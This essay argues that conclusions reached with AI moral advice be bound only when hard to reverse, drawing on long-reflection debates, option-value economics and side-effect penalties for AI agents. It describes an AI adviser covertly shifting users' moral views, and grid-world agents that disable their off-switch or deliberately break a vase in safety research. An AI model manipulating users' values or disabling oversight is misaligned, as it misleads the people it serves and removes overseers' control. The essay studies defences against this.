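# Binding only what is hard to undo: reversibility as a test for conclusions reached with AI advice

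## The problem of AI advice in moral reflection, and the proposed rule

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before making permanent choices. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord gave the idea its present form, MacAskill in interviews from 2018 and Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security* summarises Ord's three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, in which the risk of extinction or irrecoverable collapse is low and stays low, then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, reports proposals for the length of the reflection that run from centuries to a million years. MacAskill defended the longer figures in an interview included in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection*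 (2020). He argued that a civilisation that may last billions of years loses almost nothing by spending ten thousand years on the question of what is valuable, much as a person loses almost nothing by thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

The case for waiting starts from moral errors that people once held with confidence. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still held that slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay in favour of Ord's idea, argues that people who had settled the galaxy a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them, and people who had done it sixty years ago would have taken segregation. People alive now probably hold similarly mistaken views without knowing which ones. MacAskill concluded that people should do more moral research and keep options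 open in the meantime.

Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argues that humans are too flawed to build very powerful AI and need a long process of repair first. In the discussion below the essay, Ord wrote that the long reflection would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or a spread of humanity through the galaxy. Humanity would hold these back until it could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or until it had found a safer version. Everything else could go on, and Ord rejected some critics' reading of the long reflection as a freeze on all change.

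MacAskill has since made the long reflection part of a broader idea. *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, uses the word viatopia for a condition in which society has not yet settled its final goal but is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it. A teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education keeps possibilities open, and a society can likewise prepare for a destination it has not chosen. The long reflection is one possible version of viatopia. MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs includes a wide range of futures that remain possible and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

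Those two items are in tension. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill called this the lock-in paradox, because people must first lock in some institutions to prevent a sweeping lock-in of values, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. The economist Robin Hanson replied in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that a central power strong enough to protect the reflection might freeze values itself. The encyclopedia entry records a related criticism, that humanity could hardly reach existential security without making the large, irreversible decisions about global governance or space that it wanted to postpone. People therefore cannot keep every option open, but they can choose which decisions to hold back, and AI makes that choice more pressing.

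### Advisers that speed up reflection

AI might shorten the ten thousand years of debate. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thought could make more progress in a few years than unaided humans would in a thousand. In 2018 MacAskill had already sketched a division of labour in which AI systems would do moral philosophy, supplying arguments and perhaps new experiences that inform moral judgement, while humans kept the judgement itself, at least for a long time. Ethicists have proposed more modest advisers for individuals, and *AI as IA* (2025) describes two designs. An expert adviser works out what the user's stated values imply, using far more information than a person could handle. A Socratic adviser questions the user to encourage more careful thinking.

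Both designs leave the decision to a human, so either kind of adviser affects the world by changing what people think, and it may be very good at that. One of the human flaws Dai lists is that people are easy to manipulate with flattery and with philosophical arguments that only sound plausible. Current chatbots can already shift people's moral views in a conversation of about five minutes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to push participants' condemnation of an immoral act down if it started high and up if it started low, without telling the participants. Because the direction depended on each person's initial view, the shift was not evidence about how wrong the act was.

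Manipulation here means influence that changes a view by means that do not depend on whether the view is well supported. It is hard to tell apart from teaching. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, used a scoring guide that counts a changed view as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. That test is sensible for ordinary chatbots but poor for a very persuasive adviser, because successful manipulation would leave the user with the same feeling. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to reliably separate moral assistance from subtle manipulation among its open research questions. A perfectly neutral adviser would remove the problem, but *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* gives a reason to think that no adviser can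 be neutral, because nobody can do philosophy without some method, and so an adviser must already hold commitments about how to do it.

A commenter in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* illustrated the danger with arithmetic. Someone spends a century trying to factor an enormous number and finds only that 2 and 7 divide it. A helper supplies another factor, which the person confirms by division. The helper then hypnotises the person into believing that the complete factorisation is 2 × 2. The person now has a captured judgement, one that follows the adviser's wishes whatever the truth is, and will report that the advice was excellent. A bystander could still catch this error by multiplying 2 by 2. A second commenter noted that on some views of ethics there is no such check, because whatever a person concludes after reflection simply is their goal.

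### Ulysses and the Sirens

If people expect their judgement to fail, they can restrict themselves before it does. The standard illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. The Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses wants to hear it and survive. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to row on however much he begs. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, the social theorist Jon Elster argues that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes in their own preferences, and time-inconsistency, which is the tendency to abandon a plan when the time comes to carry it out. They do it by removing options, making them more costly, delaying them, or keeping themselves from learning that they exist.

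Most of these devices carry over to AI advice. A group can ban a course of action outright, impose a waiting period, or require approval from another body. It can also choose ignorance by never consulting the adviser, which avoids manipulation but loses whatever the adviser could have taught. The reasons for using these devices apply less neatly. In the traditional picture, which Elster (2003) examines in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, people decide while calm to prevent later decisions made in passion. But someone persuaded by an adviser may be calm, well informed, and able to defend the new view at length, so the closer match to their case is a change of preference.

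Ulysses also knew beforehand that the song was deadly and when his ship would be out of earshot. People who reflect with an AI adviser do not know which of its conclusions would lead them astray and which are moral discoveries comparable to the wrongness of slavery, and the advice may never stop.

Binding also works differently when a whole society does it. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people only try to bind others, never themselves. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as self-binding, and he pointed out that Ulysses bound others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. A society that restricts which moral conclusions it may act on will mostly restrict people who had no say, many of them not yet born.

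### What to bind

The simplest rule would restrict every conclusion reached with AI advice. One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay floated precommitting to the values of humanity as of 2026, on the grounds that if nearly everyone came to hold values that people of 2026 hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. The same participant noted that earlier civilisations that did likewise would have fixed the obedience of wives to husbands. A total restriction blocks corrections as well as errors, and leaves little reason to consult an adviser. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous writer who wants wise AI systems to take over most high-stakes decisions, makes a similar complaint in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, comparing a human veto to an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is fair only if people know that the AI's moral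 judgment is far better than their own. Chess players can demonstrate their skill through results that anyone can check, but moral advisers have no such results.

With no restriction, the outcome depends on whatever is most persuasive. If the conclusion led to a permanent act, an adviser with a subtle defect, or one whose owner has an agenda, would need to win the argument only once.

Restricting conclusions by their content, by banning those that look monstrous today, does not help much either. To choose what to ban, people would already need the moral knowledge that they hoped to gain by reflecting. Aristotle's list, for example, would have protected slavery. Reversibility is attractive because people can judge it, at least in part, without first settling whether a conclusion is right.

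The reversibility rule therefore restricts in advance only those conclusions that would be hard to undo once adopted. Applying it takes three steps.

1. A group, with an adviser's help, reaches a conclusion about what is right or valuable.
2. Before adopting it, the group assesses how hard adoption would be to undo. It considers the ability to reverse (whether people who wanted the earlier state back could restore it), the will to reverse (whether those in charge afterwards would want it back if the change was a mistake) and the reversal cost (everything lost in undoing the change, including harm done in the meantime).
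3. If undoing would be easy, the group may adopt the conclusion like any other. If it would be hard, a binding applies: a restriction, set beforehand, that the conclusion cannot lift merely by being reached.

The protection comes from the last clause of the third step, under which a better argument does not release a bound conclusion, since a manipulative adviser would supply one. Binding a conclusion makes people wait, or ask others, before they stake something they cannot recover on it, but it does not imply that the conclusion is false. Economists call the gain from waiting option value.

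No published author appears to state the whole of this rule, though its parts have been published. Ord comes closest when he says that the long reflection holds back radical choices and lets the rest proceed. MacAskill has said something similar more than once, for instance when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that reason, empathy and debate should guide society's values before it takes drastic actions that might lock them in. But Ord intended the long reflection to come before superintelligence, aided by narrow and safer tools such as Wikipedia and theorem provers, so his plan does not cover a superhumanly persuasive adviser. The devices for binding come from Elster, who was writing about human weakness. The step that joins these parts is to use reversibility to decide which actions a persuasive adviser may lead people to take. That step has no obvious author, and so no established defence.

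### Beliefs, values and actions

"Adopting a conclusion" can mean forming a belief, changing a value or taking an action. Suppose an adviser convinces a group that some AI systems can suffer. Members may simply believe this, or they may go further and come to care about the suffering of machines as they care about that of people. They may also act on it, say by passing a law.

The rule leaves beliefs free. There is almost no way to bind a belief except by keeping people ignorant, and a belief that nobody has acted on closes few options. The rule also leaves people's values free to change through ordinary argument and experience, because argument and experience can change them again. It mainly binds actions, including the unusual case of self-modification, in which people change their own beliefs or preferences by direct technical means.

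The rule lets an adviser change everyone's mind about everything, provided that they do not yet do anything that is hard to undo. The restriction must then hold against people who no longer see the point of it. Ulysses stayed tied to the mast because his rowers could not hear the Sirens, but if the whole society has been listening to the adviser, it is not clear who could enforce the restriction.

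### Four conclusions, sorted

Suppose the group, after long discussion with its adviser, reaches four practical conclusions. The first is that it should fund a research programme on the welfare of wild animals. If this turns out to be a mistake, the group can stop paying. It will have lost money and some researchers' time, but nothing in the programme weakens its ability or its wish to stop, so the rule leaves this conclusion free. A programme that created something nobody could recall, such as a dangerous new organism, would need a separate assessment.

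The group also concludes that AI systems should have legal rights for a trial period of five years, after which the law lapses unless legislators renew it. The end date does not make every version of this trial easy to undo. Bentham's Bulldog, who would welcome the result, expects that digital minds with political rights would eventually make nearly all decisions because there could be so many of them. If the rights include a vote and AI systems are easy to copy, the trial itself may have created the electorate that considers renewal in year five. A narrower trial that only forbids certain kinds of treatment leaves the decision with the people who began it. The rule therefore binds the version with votes and leaves the narrower one free.

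A permanent division of the resources of space is a much clearer case for binding. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill sketched a division that would give each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and let them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good, but worried that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many owners might miss it. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* points out that even with later sales and gifts, the first allocation would heavily influence the last. To reverse the division, someone would have to take galaxies away from owners who had good reason to resist.

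The last conclusion is that members of the group should edit their own preferences so that they reliably want what the adviser has shown to be good. People can now change their preferences only clumsily, such as by choosing their company or reading, or through meditation or drugs. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), expects that they will one day do it precisely, and points to self-protecting preferences, such as the wish to obey a certain religious teacher and to go on having that wish. The editing tool might be able to reverse an edit just as well as it made it, but nobody who had made this edit would want to reverse it, so the group should bind this conclusion too.

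## Why it can pay to delay what cannot be undone

Under the reversibility rule, people treat two equally attractive conclusions differently if they could back out of only one. Economists studying forests worked out a justification for this in the 1970s. The justification holds even for someone who does not mind risk, and under certain conditions it also applies to a group deciding whether to act on an adviser's conclusions.

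### Forests and highways

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a planner who must either develop a tract of wilderness or preserve it. The planner can still develop preserved land later, but cannot restore land after developing it. Nobody yet knows how much the wilderness will be worth to later generations, but people will learn more over time. The usual cost-benefit method compared the two options using the average of the wilderness's possible values. This understates the case for preservation, because a planner who waits can learn more before choosing, and so avoid developing land that turns out to be worth more preserved. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. It proves that planners who work with averages make irreversible decisions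 more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument compactly. Let X be the future benefit of developing the land minus the future benefit of preserving it. A planner who settles the question now can get at best the larger of zero and the average of X. A planner who first learns X can develop only when X is positive, and so gets the average of "X or zero, whichever is larger". Writing E for the average over the possible outcomes, the gain from deciding later is

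option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0).

This option value is never negative, because a planner who has learned the truth can always ignore it and do what seemed best before. Unlike an older economic concept of the same name, it does not depend on dislike of risk. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) analyses how option value relates to the value of information. As Fisher reports Hanemann's reading, option value is what the information is worth if the planner has not yet built on the land, since a planner who has already built cannot use it.

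### A permanent charter

Suppose a convention is writing the basic law of a new society, and its AI advisers recommend a charter that nobody could later amend. The delegates think the charter is right with probability 0.6, which would make it worth +100, and wrong with probability 0.4, which would make it worth −100. Keeping the status quo is worth 0. Only the proportions between these values matter.

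Adopting the charter now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. That is better than the status quo, so a delegate who looked only at averages would vote for it today. If the delegates wait until they know the truth, they will adopt the charter only if it is right, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. The option value is the difference, 40. Waiting is better as long as the losses from delay, including any harm that continues while a good charter goes unused, are less than 40.

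The option value shrinks as the delegates grow more confident that the charter is right. When they give this a probability p of at least one half, the option value is 100 × (1 − p). That is 50 when they think the charter is as likely to be right as wrong, and 5 when they are 95 per cent sure it is right.

An option value of 40 does not by itself mean that the delegates should wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, in reply to the economist A. M. Freeman, who had argued that option value could be negative. They answered that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting. In the charter example, the option value stays at 40 whatever the delay costs, but the net benefit of waiting is 40 minus the cost of delay, so it is negative if delay costs more than 40. Fisher and Hanemann added that Arrow and Fisher had never ruled out irreversible actions. Irreversibility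 lowers an action's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

Economists have seldom measured how large option value is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a handful of studies with mixed results. Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rican forests justified conserving more of them, but that this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and estimated how much less they would pay if they had to commit at once instead of taking another year to learn about the improvement. The difference was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average. There are no measurements for moral conclusions,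 and the +100 and −100 in the charter example are guesses that could easily matter more than the option value.

### When the delegates can repeal the charter

Most choices are less final than this charter. According to the OECD chapter, even a cleared forest can grow back as a secondary forest that looks much like the old one, though its ecology will differ. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) applies the economists' idea to the strategy of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and defines the reversibility of a move from state A to state B as the inverse of the direct cost of returning to A. If nobody can return, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. The paper's simplest example is a white cloth, which anyone can dye black but which is hard to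 make white again. The movement could ally itself with a political party, grow very large or relax its norms of honesty, and each of these would probably be harder to undo than to do. Schubert and Garfinkel still accept that growing may be right, even if nobody could undo it, if a large movement is much more valuable than a small one.

Their direct cost covers only the return to the earlier state. For a national park that someone has built on, it includes demolishing the buildings and replanting the trees, but not the tax that displaced businesses would have paid. The reversal cost in the reversibility rule also counts the harm done before the change is undone. For the charter, this wider cost is k, a single number that can cover the whole range from free repeal to permanence, much as one parameter does in the investment model of *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*. The cost of delay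 is d. The delegates' options are then as follows.

| Option | If the charter is right (0.6) | If it is wrong (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt now, with no repeal possible | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Adopt now, repeal if wrong | 100 | −k | 60 − 0.4k |
| Wait for the truth, then decide | 100 − d | −d | 60 − d |

Waiting always loses d, while adopting now loses k only in the four cases out of ten in which the charter is wrong. Waiting is therefore better only when 0.4k is greater than d. If d is 5, k must be above 12.5. This formula stops applying when k reaches 100, because the delegates would then rather live with a bad charter than repeal it. Adopting now is therefore never worth less than 20, the value of the permanent charter. The comparison also assumes that the delegates would discover a mistake as reliably by living under the charter as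 by studying it beforehand.

A charter with a reversal cost of 12 is almost the same as one with a reversal cost of 13, yet the convention should leave the first free and bind the second, because the threshold is 12.5. The threshold is d / (1 − p), so it rises to 50 if delay costs 20 instead of 5, or if the delegates are 90 per cent sure instead of 60. A group that adopts the reversibility rule therefore has to choose a threshold, because "hard to undo" does not specify one.

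The missing threshold matters less than it might seem, because mistakes close to it do little harm. With d at 5 and k at 15, adopting now is worth 54 and waiting is worth 55, so a convention that wrongly allowed immediate adoption of this charter would lose one unit. The same mistake with the permanent charter would lose 35. A rough threshold is enough if the delegates can tell large reversal costs from small ones.

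It can be hard to tell how reversible a step is, and Schubert and Garfinkel count doubt about this as a reason to hold off. They add that such doubt tends to come with doubt about the step's value, since a step that is hard to reverse is usually one that the group has never taken, so it knows little about either.

People can also overestimate the reversal cost. MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that many effects fade once people stop sustaining them. Suppose campaigners interest politicians in an issue and later decide this was a mistake. The politicians may lose interest as they turn to other business, or they may have taken up the issue eventually without the campaign. The campaigners could also tell the people they persuaded that they have changed their minds, but MichaelA expects this to matter less than fading. By the same reasoning,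 a charter that stays in force only through continual effort has a lower reversal cost than one that courts and officials keep applying by habit.

### What the delay has to bring

The delegates gain nothing by waiting unless they learn something. Schubert and Garfinkel write that reversibility does not matter when people are already certain what their options are worth or have no way of finding out more. MichaelA gives a slightly broader condition, that delay can be better than acting now only if people will later be better informed or the action will have become more beneficial.

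What the delegates learn must also be able to change their decision. Suppose a year of study produces a verdict that is correct 80 per cent of the time, whether the charter is right or wrong. The delegates would adopt the charter after a favourable verdict and drop it after an unfavourable one. Waiting is then worth 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = 40, before subtracting any losses from delay, and the option value is 20, down from 40 when the study was certain to reveal the truth. If the verdict is correct only 60 per cent of the time, an unfavourable one lowers the delegates' confidence from 60 per cent to exactly 50 per cent, where adopting and rejecting the charter are equally good. The study would never give them a reason to choose differently, so it is worth nothing, even though it is better than guessing.

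Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Freeman raised this possibility for land development, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed that it strengthens the case for doing some development early. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were less common than Freeman implied, because the main uncertainty about developing wild land is usually about what would be lost, and biologists can study that without building anything. Moral proposals seem closer to the oil example, because delegates may be unable to tell whether a charter suits people until some people have lived under it.

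Even then, how much the delegates need to act depends on how quickly acting produces information. If a small trial would teach them nearly as much as full adoption, they can run the trial and delay permanent adoption. MichaelA recommends small-scale tests of this kind, as do Schubert and Garfinkel. Trying the charter in one town for a few years would be far easier to undo than imposing it on everyone. But a trial is useful only to the extent that it resembles full adoption, and a five-year trial could not show whether a charter was sound if its effects appeared only after three generations.

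The choice must also still be available after the delay. MichaelA notes that postponement often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes forfeits the opportunity entirely. Return to the case in which waiting reveals the truth at a cost of 5, and add a 50 per cent chance that the opportunity to adopt the charter will disappear in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25, which is still more than the 20 from adopting the permanent charter now. But if the delegates could repeal the charter at a cost of 50, adopting it now would be worth 40, so they should not wait. Where both acting and waiting do permanent damage, the asymmetry that made the wilderness case simple disappears. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example, because governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions or to reverse the warming that occurs while they wait for better science.

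Finally, the people who decide later must judge soundly. Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* raises this issue for projects that alter nature to benefit wild animals. People today should want their descendants to be able to second-guess them if knowledge keeps improving, but may prefer that they can't if later people will have worse values. In the charter example, a later convention whose decisions were no better than a coin toss would adopt the charter half the time, whether or not that was right. Waiting would then be worth only 10, and the delegates would do better to adopt the charter at once. The condition also fails if the later judgement is captured.

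The part of the rule that leaves reversible choices unbound depends on the same condition. A reversible charter is worth 60 − 0.4k only if the people living under it notice that it is wrong and repeal it. If they do not, it is as permanent as an irreversible one.

### When the prospect of learning favours boldness

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the argument for waiting does not apply to every kind of choice. In his model, a person makes a first decision, receives information about an uncertain future, and then makes a second decision. Epstein kept the initial uncertainty fixed and asked how the first decision changes if the coming information is better, meaning that anyone could do at least as well with it as with the original information.

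Arrow and Fisher showed that when an irreversible choice is all-or-nothing, like the permanent charter, the prospect of better information can turn a decision to adopt now into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. The result also holds for some choices of degree. For example, a planner who can pave any fraction of a stretch of farmland, and cannot turn highway back into farms, should pave less now if better information is coming.

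With savings, the prospect of learning more does not always favor keeping options open. Someone divides their wealth among three periods, and at the start of the second period learns something about the return on investments. Consumption is irreversible because money already spent is gone, while saving keeps options open. The prospect of learning gives the person a reason to save more, so that they have money in hand when they learn where to invest it. It also gives them a reason to spend more today, because they expect to invest more wisely and be better off later. In Epstein's model, the balance depends on a single number, α, which measures aversion to risk. The person saves more if α is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

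Epstein derived these cases from a general condition. Let J be the best result the person can expect from the second period onwards, given the first decision and the beliefs they will then hold. The marginal value of the first decision is the change in J from a little more of it, and the condition depends on how this value varies with those beliefs. Better information raises the best first decision if the marginal value is a convex function of the beliefs (one that curves upwards) and lowers it if the function is concave. If the function is neither, some kinds of information raise the best first decision and others lower it.

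Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar limit. They showed that expected scientific progress should lead people to cut back early on a substance that may be toxic only if their prudence (roughly, how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the preferences in Epstein's savings problem, this again means that α is below 1.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, later defended the original result, arguing that one of Epstein's apparent exceptions comes from a mistake about which choice is flexible. In that example, a firm buys machines now and hires workers later, once it knows more about prices. Better information leads it to buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they cannot. But when workers cannot replace machines, having more machines lets the firm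 vary its output more, so buying them keeps options open. The savings case remained a real exception. In their simulations, it came from an unwillingness to let consumption vary between periods, not from risk aversion as such. They consider it a special case because standard appraisals simply add up benefits over time. Their 2005 paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, reached the same conclusion about where the effect fails.

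None of this weakens the case against hurrying into a permanent charter, which both sides accept. Their disagreement matters for commitments that come in degrees, such as how much of its resources a society should use up before it has finished reflecting. A generation that wants to keep living standards even across time could reasonably consume more now because it expects later people, with better advice, to use the remainder more wisely. As with the firm's machines, doing less is not always the more cautious choice, since an expensive library or a second independent adviser may leave a society with more options than abstaining would.

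### Why the delay should be fixed beforehand

It would be unwise for the delegates to make these calculations afresh for every proposal instead of binding themselves, because a persuasive adviser can change the numbers that go into them. Suppose the adviser raises the delegates' confidence in the permanent charter from 60 to 96 per cent without giving any sound reason. The option value they calculate falls from 40 to 4. If delay costs 5, they will now adopt the charter at once, though it is no more likely to be right than before. Confidence is the input an adviser can most directly influence, so the convention should either fix the figure before the advice begins or use a threshold that depends only on the reversal cost. The adviser may try to influence estimates of the reversal cost too, but outsiders can at least compare those with the history of similar institutions.

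Schubert and Garfinkel give a further reason. If a movement keeps getting chances to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some small minimum, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. They use this to suggest why social movements might tend to become large or political whether or not anyone planned it. The point applies more strongly to something as long as the long reflection. If a society has a 1 per cent chance each year of adopting a permanent charter, the chance that it adopts one is about 63 per cent over a century and over 99 per cent over five centuries. The chance is higher if any one member can commit everybody, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. A binding that cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent would still leave a chance of about 39 per cent over five centuries.

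## What makes an action or an institution hard to undo

In the charter example, the number k stood for the cost of repealing a bad charter. A real convention would have to estimate k from the chance that people would restore the earlier state if the change were a mistake, the cost of restoring it, and the time that would take. Reversibility is a matter of degree because each of these factors is.

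The chance of reversal depends on whether a society has both the ability and the will to reverse. The cost of reversal grows with the time it takes, because a bad charter does harm for as long as it lasts. Suppose a second convention would cost 5 and a bad charter does 2 units of harm each year. If the delegates notice their mistake and repeal the charter in three years, the reversal cost is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. That is below the threshold of 12.5 that applied when delay cost 5 and the delegates were 60 per cent confident, so the reversibility rule does not bind the charter. If repeal takes five years, the reversal cost is 15 and the rule binds it.

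A small chance that repeal fails can matter as much as repeal taking two years longer. Suppose the society manages to repeal a bad charter with probability q and otherwise bears the full loss of 100. With a three-year repeal, the expected loss from a bad charter is then 11q + 100(1 − q). If repeal fails one time in twenty, the expected loss is about 15.5, slightly worse than with a five-year repeal that is certain to succeed. The delegates should adopt the charter at once only if they are more than 98 per cent sure that people could and would repeal it.

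### Undoing a decision and undoing its effects

A parliament that introduces the death penalty can abolish it with one vote, but that does not bring back the people executed in the meantime. In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed a treaty dividing between them lands that neither had explored. They replaced it in the eighteenth century, but Brazilians still speak Portuguese. People who consider only how easily they could withdraw a decision will underestimate how hard it is to undo.

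Programmers face a small version of this problem when they let AI agents act on files and databases. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts such actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover from, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. An action is compensable if a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent with limited effort, and hard to recover from if recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.

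A new law usually meets the first two conditions, because parliament keeps the old text and can enact it again. It almost never meets the third, because people marry, move house, invest or go to prison while it is in force. By this standard, most social changes are compensable at best.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else has worked on a file after the agent changed it. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A method that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it stopped and left the conflict for a person to settle. The files were tiny and invented, so the tests illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. A convention that repeals a charter after thirty years faces the same problem on a much larger scale. Some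 of what people built under the charter can survive the repeal, but some will depend on the mistaken clause, and the longer the charter has lasted, the more will depend on it.

Restoring a saved copy doesn't undo the disclosure of information. The reversibility rule doesn't restrict beliefs, but publishing the design of a weapon is an action, and nobody can make readers forget the design.

Even single software commands are hard to assign to these classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system. His ratings matched the draft in 75 of 148 cases and were stricter in 67. They had no independent raters, so these numbers cannot show which labels were right. The disagreement does suggest that two people could use the same definitions and grade a law quite differently.

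### Reachability in grid worlds

AI researchers began measuring reversibility because a designer cannot list everything that an AI system should leave alone. In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent will break a vase that stands in its way. Some early safety methods required the agent to always be able to return its surroundings to their starting state. This protects the vase, but it also prevents the agent from cooking an omelette, because breaking an egg is irreversible.

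Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the prohibition with a penalty that the designer subtracts from the reward. An agent can then break eggs for a large reward but will not break a vase to save a second. Their penalty starts from a definition of how reachable one state of the world, y, is from another, x:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ].

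A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. If γ is 0.99, reachability is about 0.90 for a state ten steps away and about 0.37 for one a hundred steps away. The definition therefore combines the chance of return with the time it takes. It omits cost, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step is ruinous.

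The simplest penalty is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of the state the agent should have preserved. Breaking one vase incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent then has no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced relative reachability. They calculate how much less reachable each possible state is than it would have been otherwise, then average these losses.

A robot stands on square 1 of a four-square corridor, and a crate is on square 2. The robot can push the crate to the right but cannot pull it or get past it. This allows six arrangements: one with the crate on square 2, two with it on square 3 (the robot can be on square 1 or 2), and three with it on square 4. With γ at 1, the two penalties are as follows.

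| Position of the crate | Arrangements still within reach | Simple penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 2, untouched | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Square 3, after one push | 5 of 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Square 4, against the wall | 3 of 6 | 1 | 1/2 |

Both pushes are irreversible, and the simple penalty treats them alike. Relative reachability gives the second push three times the total penalty of the first, because the second push rules out three of the six arrangements instead of one. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two penalties in a two-dimensional grid world, where the shortest route to a goal pushed a box into a corner and a slightly longer route pushed it to a spot where the agent could still move it. Agents with the simple penalty took the short route, and agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

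Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. The penalty for an action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the most that the agent could expect to achieve on goal i after taking the action or after doing nothing. In the corridor, let the three goals be to have the crate on square 2, on square 3 and on square 4. If time does not matter, one push forfeits the first goal, and a push to the wall forfeits the second as well.

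An agent can learn to avoid some hard-to-undo actions without anyone knowing which goals are the right ones. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random, and as few as five were enough to make their agent avoid wedging a crate into a corner. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others. A broken machine, for example, is a setback for almost anyone who might have used it.

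The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a measure that counted only losses would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues compared several methods in five small grid worlds, and only the full version of their own passed every test. The original version of relative reachability failed two. It let the agent disable its off-switch. It also led an agent that had been rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt to put the vase back so that it broke, because it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted and the vase was in pieces. Turner and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this comparison in a revised version of their paper.

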